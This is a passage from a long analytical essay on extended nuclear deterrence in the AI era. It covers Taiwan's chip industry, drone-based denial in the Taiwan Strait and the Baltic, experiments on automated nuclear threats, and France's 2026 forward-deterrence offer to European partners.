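If advanced chips decide who leads in AI, China has more reason to want Taiwan too. Suppose the island is worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China, and either would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Their critical risks, the highest chances of nuclear war they would accept before giving way, are 1% for the United States and 3% for China. If the AI contest adds 10 to each side's stake, these rise to 2% and 4%. China still has the larger stake, and a crisis could become more dangerous before either side gave way.

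China would probably not get working factories by seizing Taiwan. TSMC's machines need foreign parts and technicians, and the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would presumably withhold both. But a country that is behind in AI could gain just by stopping production. China has its own, less advanced chip industry, while American companies would lose the source of most of their processors. A blockade or a few missiles might be enough to stop production, and China might see Taiwan, like a data centre in Japan, as a less dangerous target than American soil.

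Moving chip factories to Arizona would reduce China's temptation to attack Taiwan to slow American AI, because stopping production in Taiwan would then do less harm. Lutnick told Taiwan "it's vital for you to have us produce 50%" (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025)). Reducing that temptation may be the best argument for his claim, though he did not make it. But the factories will take years to build, and if Chinese leaders want to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, they have a reason to do it before the factories open.

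## Autonomous weapons in the Taiwan Strait and the Baltic: defence in place of a nuclear threat

A guarantor whose nuclear promise is in doubt can instead help its ally defeat an invasion. To be deterred, the adversary then only has to believe that its attack would fail, not that an American president would risk a nuclear strike on Los Angeles to defend Taipei. Cheap drones have made this option more attractive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because a small army can use them to destroy expensive tanks and ships. The United States and Taiwan are trying to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons, and the countries on NATO's eastern flank are lining their borders with drones and sensors.

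### Convincing an attacker that it would lose

Glenn Snyder thought denial more believable than punishment, but it can still fail. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that it usually fails when a government thinks, often wrongly, that it can win quickly and with few losses. Hitler repeatedly put off attacking France in the winter of 1939, when his generals expected a long war, and attacked the following May with a plan designed to win quickly.

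Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from a successful invasion and lose 30 from a failed one. It should attack only if it puts its chance of success above 60%. If better defences reduce that chance from 90% to 50%, the attack stops being worthwhile even if nobody expects a nuclear response.

The attacker makes this estimate itself and may get it wrong. In February 2022 Ukraine had an army strong enough to save Kyiv, but Vladimir Putin expected to take the city within days, so the army did not deter him. New weapons are especially easy to underestimate. An ally that relies on them has to reveal enough about them to worry the adversary without giving away how to defeat them.

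As Yamashita explains, Snyder also thought stronger local defences would support the nuclear promise if they kept the attacker from seizing territory at once, because a president is unlikely to use nuclear weapons to undo a completed conquest. But very large conventional forces would weaken it by suggesting that the patron wanted to avoid nuclear war, and a long conventional war would give the patron's leaders time to become cautious. Snyder put the turning point for NATO at about 40 divisions.

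### NATO's plan to stop Soviet armour

In November 1984 NATO endorsed Follow-On Forces Attack, a plan that General Bernard Rogers, its supreme commander in Europe, had championed. Soviet doctrine called for ground forces to attack in successive waves. NATO's troops would fight the first wave at the border while aircraft, missiles and artillery used precision munitions against the forces behind it, some of them hundreds of kilometres away.

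The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the plan in 1987 and reported in its *Principal Findings* that NATO could carry out only a little of it. NATO had too few sensors to find moving units and too few suitable munitions, and it could not destroy targets quickly after detecting them. Each part had to work, since a missile is no use if nobody can find the tanks. The Soviets could also respond by moving more forces forward before they attacked, or by mixing their units with NATO's early in the battle.

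European governments were slow to pay. *European Views on FOFA*, a later chapter of the same report, describes their "great reluctance to buy U.S. weapons". At first they would discuss only systems with a range of about 30 kilometres, but by 1987 they were considering ranges of 150 kilometres. The French feared that stronger conventional defences would weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation, much as Snyder had warned. The Cold War ended before anyone could find out whether the plan would work.

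### Filling the strait

An army invading Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of open water in ships that are hard to hide. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) reports that in August 2023 the American command in the Pacific first used "Hellscape" to describe a future battle there. That month the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took over the command in 2024, said he wanted to make Chinese forces miserable for a month to give the rest of his own forces time to arrive.

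The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years, but by the August 2025 deadline it had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. That December it began a separate programme to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028, at roughly $3,000 each. Most of these will have a range of a few tens of kilometres at most, so they could help Taiwan only if they were on the island before a war began. The U.S. Army has also formed a command that combines missile launchers with attack drones and uncrewed boats (Lariosa, 2026, *U.S. Army Stands Up New Command to Counter China's Area Denial Strategy*), but its main units are in Washington state.

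Taiwan has about 2,000 Altius-600 attack drones from the American company Anduril. They hit targets at sea for the first time in June 2026 (Lariosa's *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets*). Each can fly about 160 kilometres with a four-kilogram warhead. Together their warheads weigh about eight tonnes, as much as those of 37 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, of which Taiwan has ordered 400. The drones could damage radars and small landing craft but would be unlikely to sink a large transport. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian troops had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. The current version may be better, but China could probably jam it at least as heavily as Russia did.

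Taiwan wants its own industry to make 180,000 drones a year by 2028, up from about 10,000 in 2024. President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion in November 2025, partly for drones, but opposition parties held it up for months in the legislature they control. An American diplomat has urged the island to build a "hornet's nest" of drones (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict*). Laird (2026), in *Beyond Arms Sales*, argues for building a fleet of uncrewed boats in Taiwan, which makes sense because a Chinese blockade could stop deliveries from abroad.

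In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published the results of 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China failed in most of them, though the defenders usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The games came before the hellscape plan, so they do not show how much drones would have helped. They suggest that denial in the strait still depends on an American president's decision to fight, even if that decision is easier than a nuclear one.

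China has publicly treated the hellscape plan with contempt. A defence ministry spokesman said its American supporters "should prepare to burn in hell". Easton finds that many Chinese military experts nevertheless take the plan seriously and have proposed shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines to counter it. He judges that the Communist Party finds the plan worrying but probably does not think the Americans have made it work, which is reasonable given how few drones they have delivered.

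### What drones have done in Ukraine

The war in the Black Sea is the most encouraging precedent for Taiwan. Ukraine had almost no navy left, yet by early 2024 it had sunk or disabled about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles and uncrewed boats. Russia had moved most of the remaining ships away from Sevastopol. But Russia could withdraw its ships and continue the war on land, whereas China would have to keep sending ships, and it has far more of them.

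The Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed on land. It also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Ukraine made up for this by producing about two million drones in 2024. If Taiwan's 2,000 Altius drones failed at the same rate, 400 to 800 would reach their targets.

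Both armies also adapt quickly. Russian jamming cut the success rate of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from about 70% to 6% within months. When jamming began to defeat radio-controlled drones, Russia and then Ukraine flew drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. Another answer is software that guides a drone to its target after it loses contact with its operator. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) argues that victory in such a war will require dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, which radios and radars use.

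A stockpile bought in peacetime could therefore be out of date within weeks of an invasion. A patron with a large AI lead might rewrite its allies' software faster than the adversary could change its jammers, which would strengthen denial. The patron could do less to make up for an ally's small territory. Russia still holds about a fifth of Ukraine after more than four years of war, and an Estonian government would not consider a defence successful if it left Russia holding a fifth of Estonia.

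### The Baltic border

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran war games in 2014 and 2015 in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. It estimated that about seven NATO brigades, three of them with heavy armour, could prevent such a rapid defeat. Gerson, an American defence analyst, considers denying an attacker a quick victory central to modern conventional deterrence, since an attacker that wins before help arrives can present the guarantor with a fait accompli.

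Poland is spending about $2.5 billion on East Shield, a belt of obstacles, surveillance equipment and anti-drone defences along its eastern border, and in January 2026 it ordered 18 batteries of anti-drone weapons. Estonia planned 600 border bunkers at a cost of about €60 million, but only the first few were in place at the end of 2025. The European Union wants a network of drone defences to start operating by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later. It announced the network after about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025 and allied fighters shot some down with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

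NATO also wants to connect these defences. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the U.S. Army in Europe, described an Eastern Flank Deterrence Line that would link sensors and launchers through shared software, starting in the Baltic states. Thomas Lowin, a German general, said in January 2026 that the alliance hoped to have a largely automated zone along the border by the end of 2027. An attacker would have to get past robots and drones before reaching NATO's soldiers, though a person would still decide whether to use lethal force.

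Drones could help the attacker too. The Wall Street Journal described a 2025 exercise in Estonia where about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, "destroyed" 17 of NATO's armoured vehicles in half a day. The NATO troops had not concealed themselves well from the air. Training could correct that, but a Russian army with four years' experience of drone warfare would start with an advantage.

### Weapons that need the patron's software

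The software for the eastern flank is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from many sensors and recommends targets. NATO's top commander, an American general, told Reuters that he had found nothing else that could combine such varied data so flexibly (The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*). France expects to have its own system in the field by mid-2027. Germany left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar system, and a person familiar with the process said the alternatives should do about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The Netherlands wants to replace Palantir within two years, though its arms procurement minister complained that European expertise was "very fragmented".

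*Europeanising NATO* (ICDS, November 2026), a study by an Estonian research institute, concludes that European allies must be able to use AI in war without the United States. Its main concern is the advanced models that would coordinate attacks on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. It also raises a problem that would remain even if Washington withheld nothing. The Europeans had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow NATO's shared principles for responsible use, but the second Trump administration has put speed ahead of many of those concerns. An ally could therefore have full access to a system and still be unwilling to use it as its makers intended. *The Neo-Prime Time* (ICDS, 2026) warns that Europe risks falling behind in military AI despite its ambition to be more independent.

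In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, a partner at war, for about a week to push Kyiv towards negotiations. Satellite links are another weak point. In November 2026 Ukraine reported disruptions along the entire front to its access to SpaceX, the American company that provides much of its battlefield internet. Reuters did not give a cause, and a technical fault would have done as much damage as a political decision.

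The attacker in the earlier example needed a 60% chance of success. The table shows how likely the attacker must think the patron is to fight before its overall chance of success falls to 60%.

| What the ally has | Attacker's chance if the patron stays out | Attacker's chance if the patron fights | Chance of the patron fighting needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | 90% | 20% | 43% |
| Drones it controls | 70% | 10% | 17% |
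| Drones the patron can switch off | 90% | 10% | 38% |

If an ally controls its own drones, the patron's promise can be much less believable and still deter an attack. But when the drones depend on the patron's models and data, the ally may lose both the drones and the patron's support in the same crisis, so the promise has to be almost as believable as it would without drones. Europe could reduce this risk by running downloadable models on its own computers, since nobody can switch those off remotely and in late 2026 the best were only months behind the leading closed models. Europe would still need satellites and a supply of chips.

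A patron may want an off switch for an ally's long-range drones because the ally could use them to start a wider war or strike targets that the patron considers too dangerous. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones without telling Washington in advance. Hanacek and Richards say in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that Russia lost more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed perhaps half of them. Even if the lower estimate is right, weapons built to help a small country defend itself can damage an adversary's nuclear forces, which could make that adversary more willing to strike early.

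### If the invasion fails

Planners in the 1980s understood that stopping an invasion might not end the danger. In 1984 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO On the Upbeat* described an imagined battle in which Follow-On Forces Attack had stopped the Soviet advance, so that the Warsaw Pact, rather than NATO, had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The article counted this as a victory, and for NATO's armies it was, but West Germany could still have suffered a nuclear attack.

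In a 2024 study of the same problem over Taiwan, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 15 war games that allowed nuclear use. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team's invasion was close to failing. A similar risk arose in the war in Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, according to press reports cited in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson that November without using nuclear weapons, but the retreat was orderly and left Russia holding most of the territory it had taken.

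The critical-risk formula shows why this stage is hard for a patron. In the last section's example, the critical risk over Taiwan was 1% for the United States and 3% for China. If defeat endangered the government in Beijing, China's stake might rise from 30 to 100 and its critical risk to 10%, while the American risk stayed at 1%. The United States could then win the battle in the strait and still give way to a nuclear threat. It could lower the danger by offering China a tolerable way to end the war. Denial makes this stage less likely because it may keep China from invading, but it does not replace the nuclear guarantee if China invades anyway.

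### Soldiers, machines and tripwires

If machines replace American soldiers on an ally's border, an attack there might not kill any Americans. This would matter a great deal if troops deter attacks by acting as tripwires, as Kennedy suggested to de Gaulle in 1961.

The American political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that small tripwire forces deter attacks. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), they argue that troops meant to deter an attack should be able to shift the local balance of power on their own. An attacker that expects to win before reinforcements arrive may accept the risk of killing a few foreign soldiers. The United States had about 500 military advisers in South Korea in June 1950, and North Korea invaded anyway. Washington then went to war, but the purpose of a tripwire is to prevent the attack. Poast and Reiter give a shorter version of the argument in *Death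 Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021).

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for a government to stay out of a war, because the deaths of its troops would arouse nationalism at home. But in survey experiments on Americans, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found that deaths among deployed troops raised support for war less than tripwire theory assumes. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence held better for American allies when more American forces were on their territory, and worse when more were nearby but outside it. This result is consistent with both views, since forces on an ally's territory may deter an attack because they can help defend against it or because their deaths would draw their government into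 the war.

The loss of a machine seems to provoke less anger than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, found that players in war games also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to that of a crewed aircraft.

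If Reiter and Poast are right, a few hundred soldiers did little to deter an attack, and an ally should welcome enough drones to change the outcome of a battle. Drones would also mean fewer deaths among the patron's soldiers in a conventional war, so a president might send drones sooner. But a president who has lost only machines can more easily decide to go no further. An ally would do best to have both drones and foreign soldiers, as Lithuania will if its drones support the brigade of about 5,000 German soldiers that should be complete in 2027.

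### Letting a computer make the threat

An adversary could try to overcome a defence by denial with a threat to use nuclear weapons automatically, without a human decision. In *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how British people would react to such a threat. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Putin warns NATO not to attack his troops with missiles or strike aircraft, the weapons NATO would need to stop him.

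Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024 with less dramatic wording, and then on 117 members of Parliament. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe. In one version Putin kept the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

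In the first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or left to Putin's decision, raised the share of respondents who thought nuclear use likely from 35% to 56% and reduced support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft from 54% to 45%. Automation added about 12 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed using missiles and aircraft, compared with 11% when Putin kept the decision. In the second experiment, automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for fighting was no longer statistically significant.

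The threats frightened Members of Parliament less. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when a computer would. Although the last two figures are nearly the same, members were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less certain about a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

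Automation therefore seems to make a threat somewhat more effective, but the benefit would probably be smaller in practice than in the experiments. Participants were told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would seldom be sure of that, or that Putin had no way to override it. Survey respondents also have much less at stake than a cabinet with allied troops under fire.

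*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) does not recommend systems that give a computer control of nuclear weapons, and calls them "incredibly dangerous". A false alarm could start a war. In September 1983, a computer warned of an American missile attack, and war might have followed if Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had reported the warning instead of judging it an error. There is almost no data on nuclear war with which to train an AI system. Hackers might interfere with it, it could act too fast for anyone to correct a mistake, and people who could stop it might trust it too much. In the paper's first experiment, the public thought accidental nuclear use about 13 points more likely when a computer had control.

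In principle, a patron could use the same method to support a guarantee. If an attack on Estonia automatically set off an American nuclear response, the response would not depend on a president's decision. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed an automated system for retaliation after an attack on the United States. Extending it to allies would not reduce the damage from a nuclear war (*D*), and it would expose both Americans and Estonians to a sensor's mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz tested only a Russian threat, so they offer no direct evidence that an ally would find an automated American promise reassuring. They list the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as having made commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command.

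## Europe's search for a second guarantee, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several European governments sought nuclear protection to supplement that of the United States, because they doubted that Washington still cared enough about defending them (*V*). The damage the United States could expect from a nuclear war over Europe (*D*) had hardly changed, since Russian missiles threatened American cities about as much as they had for decades. France offered to help, and Germany, Poland and several others accepted.

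### Greenland and the new American strategy

On the night he won the German election in February 2025, Friedrich Merz said he wanted to make Europe independent of the United States, step by step. In early March, days after Donald Trump's public quarrel with Ukraine's president in the White House, a poll for the German broadcaster ARD found that only 16% of Germans considered the United States a partner they could trust. On 7 March, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland had to consider options involving nuclear weapons.

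The dispute over Greenland went further, because it made Denmark worry that the United States would attack it, not just stay out of a war. On 5 January 2026 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on a NATO country would mean the end of the alliance. On 17 January Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs, but four days later he withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. RUSI's *NATO 3.0* treats his earlier refusal to rule out force, along with his talk of absorbing Canada, as the most damaging thing the United States had done to its allies' confidence.

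The Pentagon published its new National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026. According to DW, the Pentagon expects allies outside the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific to lead their own defence, with "critical but more limited" American help. Van Hooft notes that Europe now ranks third among American priorities, though the United States still promises it nuclear protection. The Pentagon also intends to favour the allies that spend the most on defence. PISM's *US Publishes New National Defense Strategy* (2026), a Polish analysis, presents this as a chance for Poland to keep substantial military ties with Washington.

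American officials insist that only the conventional part of the guarantee is changing. Van Hooft doubts that it can be separated so neatly from the nuclear part, because the United States has less to lose in Europe if it has fewer soldiers there. In the critical-risk formula, withdrawing troops lowers *V* and leaves *D* unchanged. Until European armies fill the gap, NATO might also have to rely on its nuclear threat earlier in a war.

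Later in 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran without notifying the allies. The administration then criticised the allies for not sending ships to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO. By June only 11% of Europeans polled regarded the United States as an ally. Neither this poll nor the Gallup surveys after the fall of Kabul measured whether people expected American help in a war.

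### Macron's offer

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron spoke at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, and announced a policy he called forward deterrence. He said that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer publish the total (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*, 2026). CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* puts the existing arsenal at about 290 warheads and describes the increase as the first since 1992.

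Macron justified the increase by citing rivals' better missile defences and the possibility that several adversaries might act together. CSIS thinks he also wanted to reassure allies, who had learned from the Americans to care about numbers. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) reports that the armed forces minister expected the new warheads by about 2030. France has not announced more submarines or aircraft to carry them.

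Forward deterrence allows partners to join French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with their own conventional forces. They may also host French nuclear-capable aircraft for short periods. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners. Norway had joined them by June, according to the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*.

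France would not keep nuclear weapons permanently at allied bases, though a Rafale fighter might bring one there in a crisis. In peacetime, French aircraft do not fly with nuclear weapons. Several newspapers reported that France would station nuclear weapons abroad, which Fayet says is a misreading.

The French president would still decide alone whether to use France's nuclear weapons, and would not share the planning or the definition of France's vital interests. Macron also said that there would be no guarantee "in the strict sense", because a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and make an adversary less uncertain. Rühle sees the American promise in a similar way, as merely declining to rule out a nuclear response. But the United States has also had large forces in Europe and decades of nuclear planning with its allies. France has neither, and wants its partners to supply much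 of the conventional strength, including early warning, air defence and long-range missiles.

France has its own reasons for dispersing its aircraft. In the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an official describes the first objective as giving France "greater strategic depth". Aircraft spread across Europe are harder to destroy than aircraft at a few French bases. The offer can still be sincere, and if France needs Polish or Swedish airfields to protect its own deterrent, it has another reason to defend those countries. Russia would also have another reason to attack the airfields.

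Countries do not have to participate to come under France's protection. The ministry says the European dimension of French vital interests extends beyond the participating countries, because Europe cannot have two levels of security. A partner that hosts French aircraft therefore receives no firmer promise than a neighbour that does not. The partner has to hope that Russia will see the aircraft as a sign of a firmer French commitment.

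### Cooperation with Britain, Germany and Sweden

Britain and France had moved closer before the speech. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated. They also declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries, but did not promise that the response would be nuclear. A joint steering group on nuclear policy, capabilities and operations first met on 10 December 2025, and that winter senior British officials observed a French nuclear air exercise for the first time.

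In October 2026 British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes an analyst who called this "a revolution" for a French force that had always operated alone. The two countries' obligations still differ. The UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation* welcomed Macron's proposals but confirmed that Britain's nuclear forces remain declared to the defence of NATO. Britain also draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, so its force would be hard to sustain for long after a complete break with Washington.

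Germany obtained its own nuclear steering group. In a joint statement on the day of Macron's speech, quoted by Euronews (2026), France and Germany promised that German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises and that there would be visits to strategic sites. On 16 July, two Rafales from the French nuclear air force flew with two German Eurofighters, according to The Aviationist (2026). The flight involved no nuclear forces, but the next day the two governments announced that Germany would take part in a French nuclear exercise. The Arms Control Association's *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* describes the main French exercise, Poker, as a simulated nuclear raid in which Rafales carry unarmed cruise missiles.

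The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* reports that French Rafales and a tanker aircraft operated with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden from 16 to 18 November. No nuclear weapons were involved. By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that France was working with ten European countries on plans to deploy nuclear-capable French jets (Meduza, *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent* says the plans include new infrastructure and links for communications, early warning and intelligence. Such links could matter more than the flights, because an ally with better information would have a better chance of influencing a French president in a crisis, though it would still have no vote.

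### Whether France is easier to believe

France has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. The American and British figures below are estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group.

| | United States | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 3,700 | About 290 before the increase | About 225 |
| Nuclear weapons kept with European allies | About 100 bombs | None | None |
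| Takes part in NATO nuclear planning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who decides on use | President | President | Prime minister |

The difference in numbers may not matter much for deterring an invasion. Suppose Russia would gain 20 from conquering an ally and lose 1,000 from American retaliation or 500 from French retaliation. By George's formula, a 2% chance of American retaliation or a 4% chance of French retaliation would be enough to deter Russia. France's threat would have to be twice as believable, which is possible if France cares much more about the ally.

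France probably cares more about Germany than the United States does. The two countries share a border and a currency, and a Russian army in Germany would endanger France directly. De Gaulle made this argument to Kennedy when he spoke of the width of the Rhine. The argument is weaker for countries farther east. In *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, asks why anyone should believe that France would risk Paris to protect Tallinn or Warsaw. He points out that France now faces the question it once put to Washington.

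A war in Europe would be more likely to reach France than the United States. The European Policy Centre (2025) calculates that Russian missiles in Belarus and Kaliningrad could threaten Berlin, Warsaw, Stockholm and potentially Paris. France therefore has a stake in the outcome, but its president also has a strong reason to be careful, because a few dozen warheads could ruin a country of France's size.

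French politics are another difficulty, since allies who worry about American elections would have to worry about French ones too. Macron cannot run in the presidential election of spring 2027. Before his speech, opponents accused him of giving away the French deterrent. Fayet found their reactions afterwards fairly restrained: Marine Le Pen's party accepted that France would keep sole control but complained that the plan was unclear. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026) warns that French politics could still undo the policy before it takes hold.

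A second guarantee can help even if it is weaker than the first. If Russia sees a 10% chance that the United States would retaliate and a 5% chance that France would, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would retaliate is 14.5%. NATO has long argued that separate centres of decision complicate an attacker's calculations. But an ally facing invasion would find 14.5% little more comforting than 10%, so a second guarantor can help to deter Russia without doing much to reassure Poland, as Healey's formula suggests.

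The partners have mostly treated the French offer as an addition to the American guarantee. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands continue to host American nuclear bombs, and Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. In 1963 American officials warned that following de Gaulle might force the United States to reconsider its role in Europe. This time Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, called a larger European nuclear contribution "appropriate and reasonable", but doubted that France could provide a nuclear umbrella for the continent.

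### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

The best statistical evidence on stationing nuclear weapons abroad is still Fuhrmann and Sechser's 2014 study of the years 1950 to 2000. It found that having a nuclear-armed ally protects a country, but hosting that ally's weapons adds no measurable protection. The study distinguished two ways for a patron to show commitment. The patron can sign a defence pact, which makes abandoning the ally later more damaging to its reputation, or it can commit resources in advance by sending weapons.

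This finding is discouraging for forward deterrence. A few visiting Rafales would presumably deter no more than permanently stationed bombs, and France refuses to give the firm commitment that seemed to matter in the study. However, France already has defence obligations to its partners through NATO and, for most of them, the European Union. Fuhrmann and Sechser would have counted Poland as an ally of three nuclear powers even before Macron's speech. Their results therefore give little reason to expect the speech to change Russian behaviour, but they do not show that French protection is worthless.

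The study has limits too. Patrons tend to send weapons to the allies in most danger, such as West Germany and South Korea. If those allies would otherwise have suffered more attacks, a simple comparison would hide some of the weapons' effect. Also, nearly all the weapons were American or Soviet, so the record contains little evidence about a small nuclear power that sends aircraft temporarily.

Stationing may reduce allies' desire for their own nuclear weapons even if it adds nothing to deterrence. Ford credits NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements with this effect, and Macron gave preventing proliferation as one of his aims. Lawfare warns that if France fails to convince its partners, Washington may have to choose between pressuring an ally and accepting another nuclear-armed state.

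### Ford's smaller warhead

Ford thinks the French force is too inflexible to protect other countries. Most of its warheads are on submarines. A French president who wanted to answer a single Russian nuclear strike in Estonia could fire one submarine missile, but Moscow might mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. Firing it could also reveal the submarine's position and endanger the force that protects France. The alternative is an air-launched cruise missile. France reportedly has only about 50 of these, and their warheads have yields of 150 to 300 kilotons, 10 to 20 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

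Ford proposes that France, perhaps with Britain, develop a small nuclear warhead that would fit inside missiles European countries already own or plan to buy for conventional war. One candidate is the Storm Shadow cruise missile. Several countries are also developing ground-launched missiles that may reach 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres. In a crisis, a French or British crew could replace a missile's ordinary warhead with the nuclear one. He would also consider letting other NATO countries deliver the warheads in wartime, under rules like those for American nuclear bombs.

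The designers could start from old British or French warheads, and computer simulation could reduce the need for a nuclear test. Ford expects more trouble from the electronics, which would have to work safely with several different missiles. France and Britain could also struggle to make enough plutonium cores because their production capacity is limited. If the warhead worked, a president could answer a small nuclear attack with a small one instead of choosing between surrender and a strike on Russian cities.

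The plan would also lead Russia to see every such missile as a possible nuclear weapon. Ford replies that Russia has fired many nuclear-capable missiles at Ukraine and nobody assumed that a nuclear war had begun. This is weak evidence, because Ukraine has no nuclear force to lose and could not have answered a mistaken warning with nuclear weapons. Russia could respond with nuclear weapons, and if it saw dozens of European missiles heading for its command posts, it would have to decide within minutes what they carried.

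Ford also argues that Russia could not destroy so many scattered missiles before Europe used them. That may be true, but he admits that the warheads would be vulnerable while they sat in a few storage sites. Russia might be more tempted to attack those sites early when the allies prepared to disperse the warheads.

Macron already rejected the strategy behind the proposal in March, when he said that French nuclear weapons are exclusively strategic and ruled out a graduated nuclear response. French doctrine allows a single nuclear warning shot, never repeated, before a much larger attack. Smaller warheads might make a French threat on Estonia's behalf easier to believe, but they would also revive the fear in Couve's 1961 account that the nuclear powers would fight their war on other countries' territory.

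### One submarine at sea

France has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea. Britain also has four and tries to do the same. Advances in AI could threaten these small forces more than the American one, because an adversary would have fewer submarines to find. The table gives the chance that an adversary finds every submarine at sea, assuming each search is independent and the United States has eight on patrol.

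| Chance of finding each submarine | One French | One French and one British | Eight American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 43% |

Extra warheads would not help if an adversary found the only French submarine on patrol. A second submarine on patrol would help much more, and Britain could provide one without new construction if the two countries planned their patrols together. Treating the two submarines' chances of being found as independent is optimistic, though, because a new way of finding French submarines would probably work on British ones too.

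An adversary could also try to follow the submarines from port. All four French boats are based at Île Longue, so underwater drones could wait off the Breton coast instead of searching the whole Atlantic. But France could hunt the drones close to home with ships, aircraft and its own sensors. A submarine that escaped into the open ocean would have a large area to hide in, the same advantage Stefanick describes for American submarines.

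Russia, the most likely adversary, is not well placed to use AI against French submarines. It has almost no AI industry and would have to build large numbers of drones and sensors. Chinese help could change that, and Macron has spoken of Russia's growing dependence on China. But a decisive American lead would endanger the submarines only if the United States became hostile or Russia stole the technology.

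Missile defence could also weaken the French deterrent. One French submarine carries about 80 warheads by outside estimates. A Russian defence that stopped 90% of them would let about eight through, while one that stopped 99% would let through 0.8 on average. The French increase in warheads is meant partly to address this problem, but putting a quarter more on each submarine would raise the average against the 99% defence only to 1.

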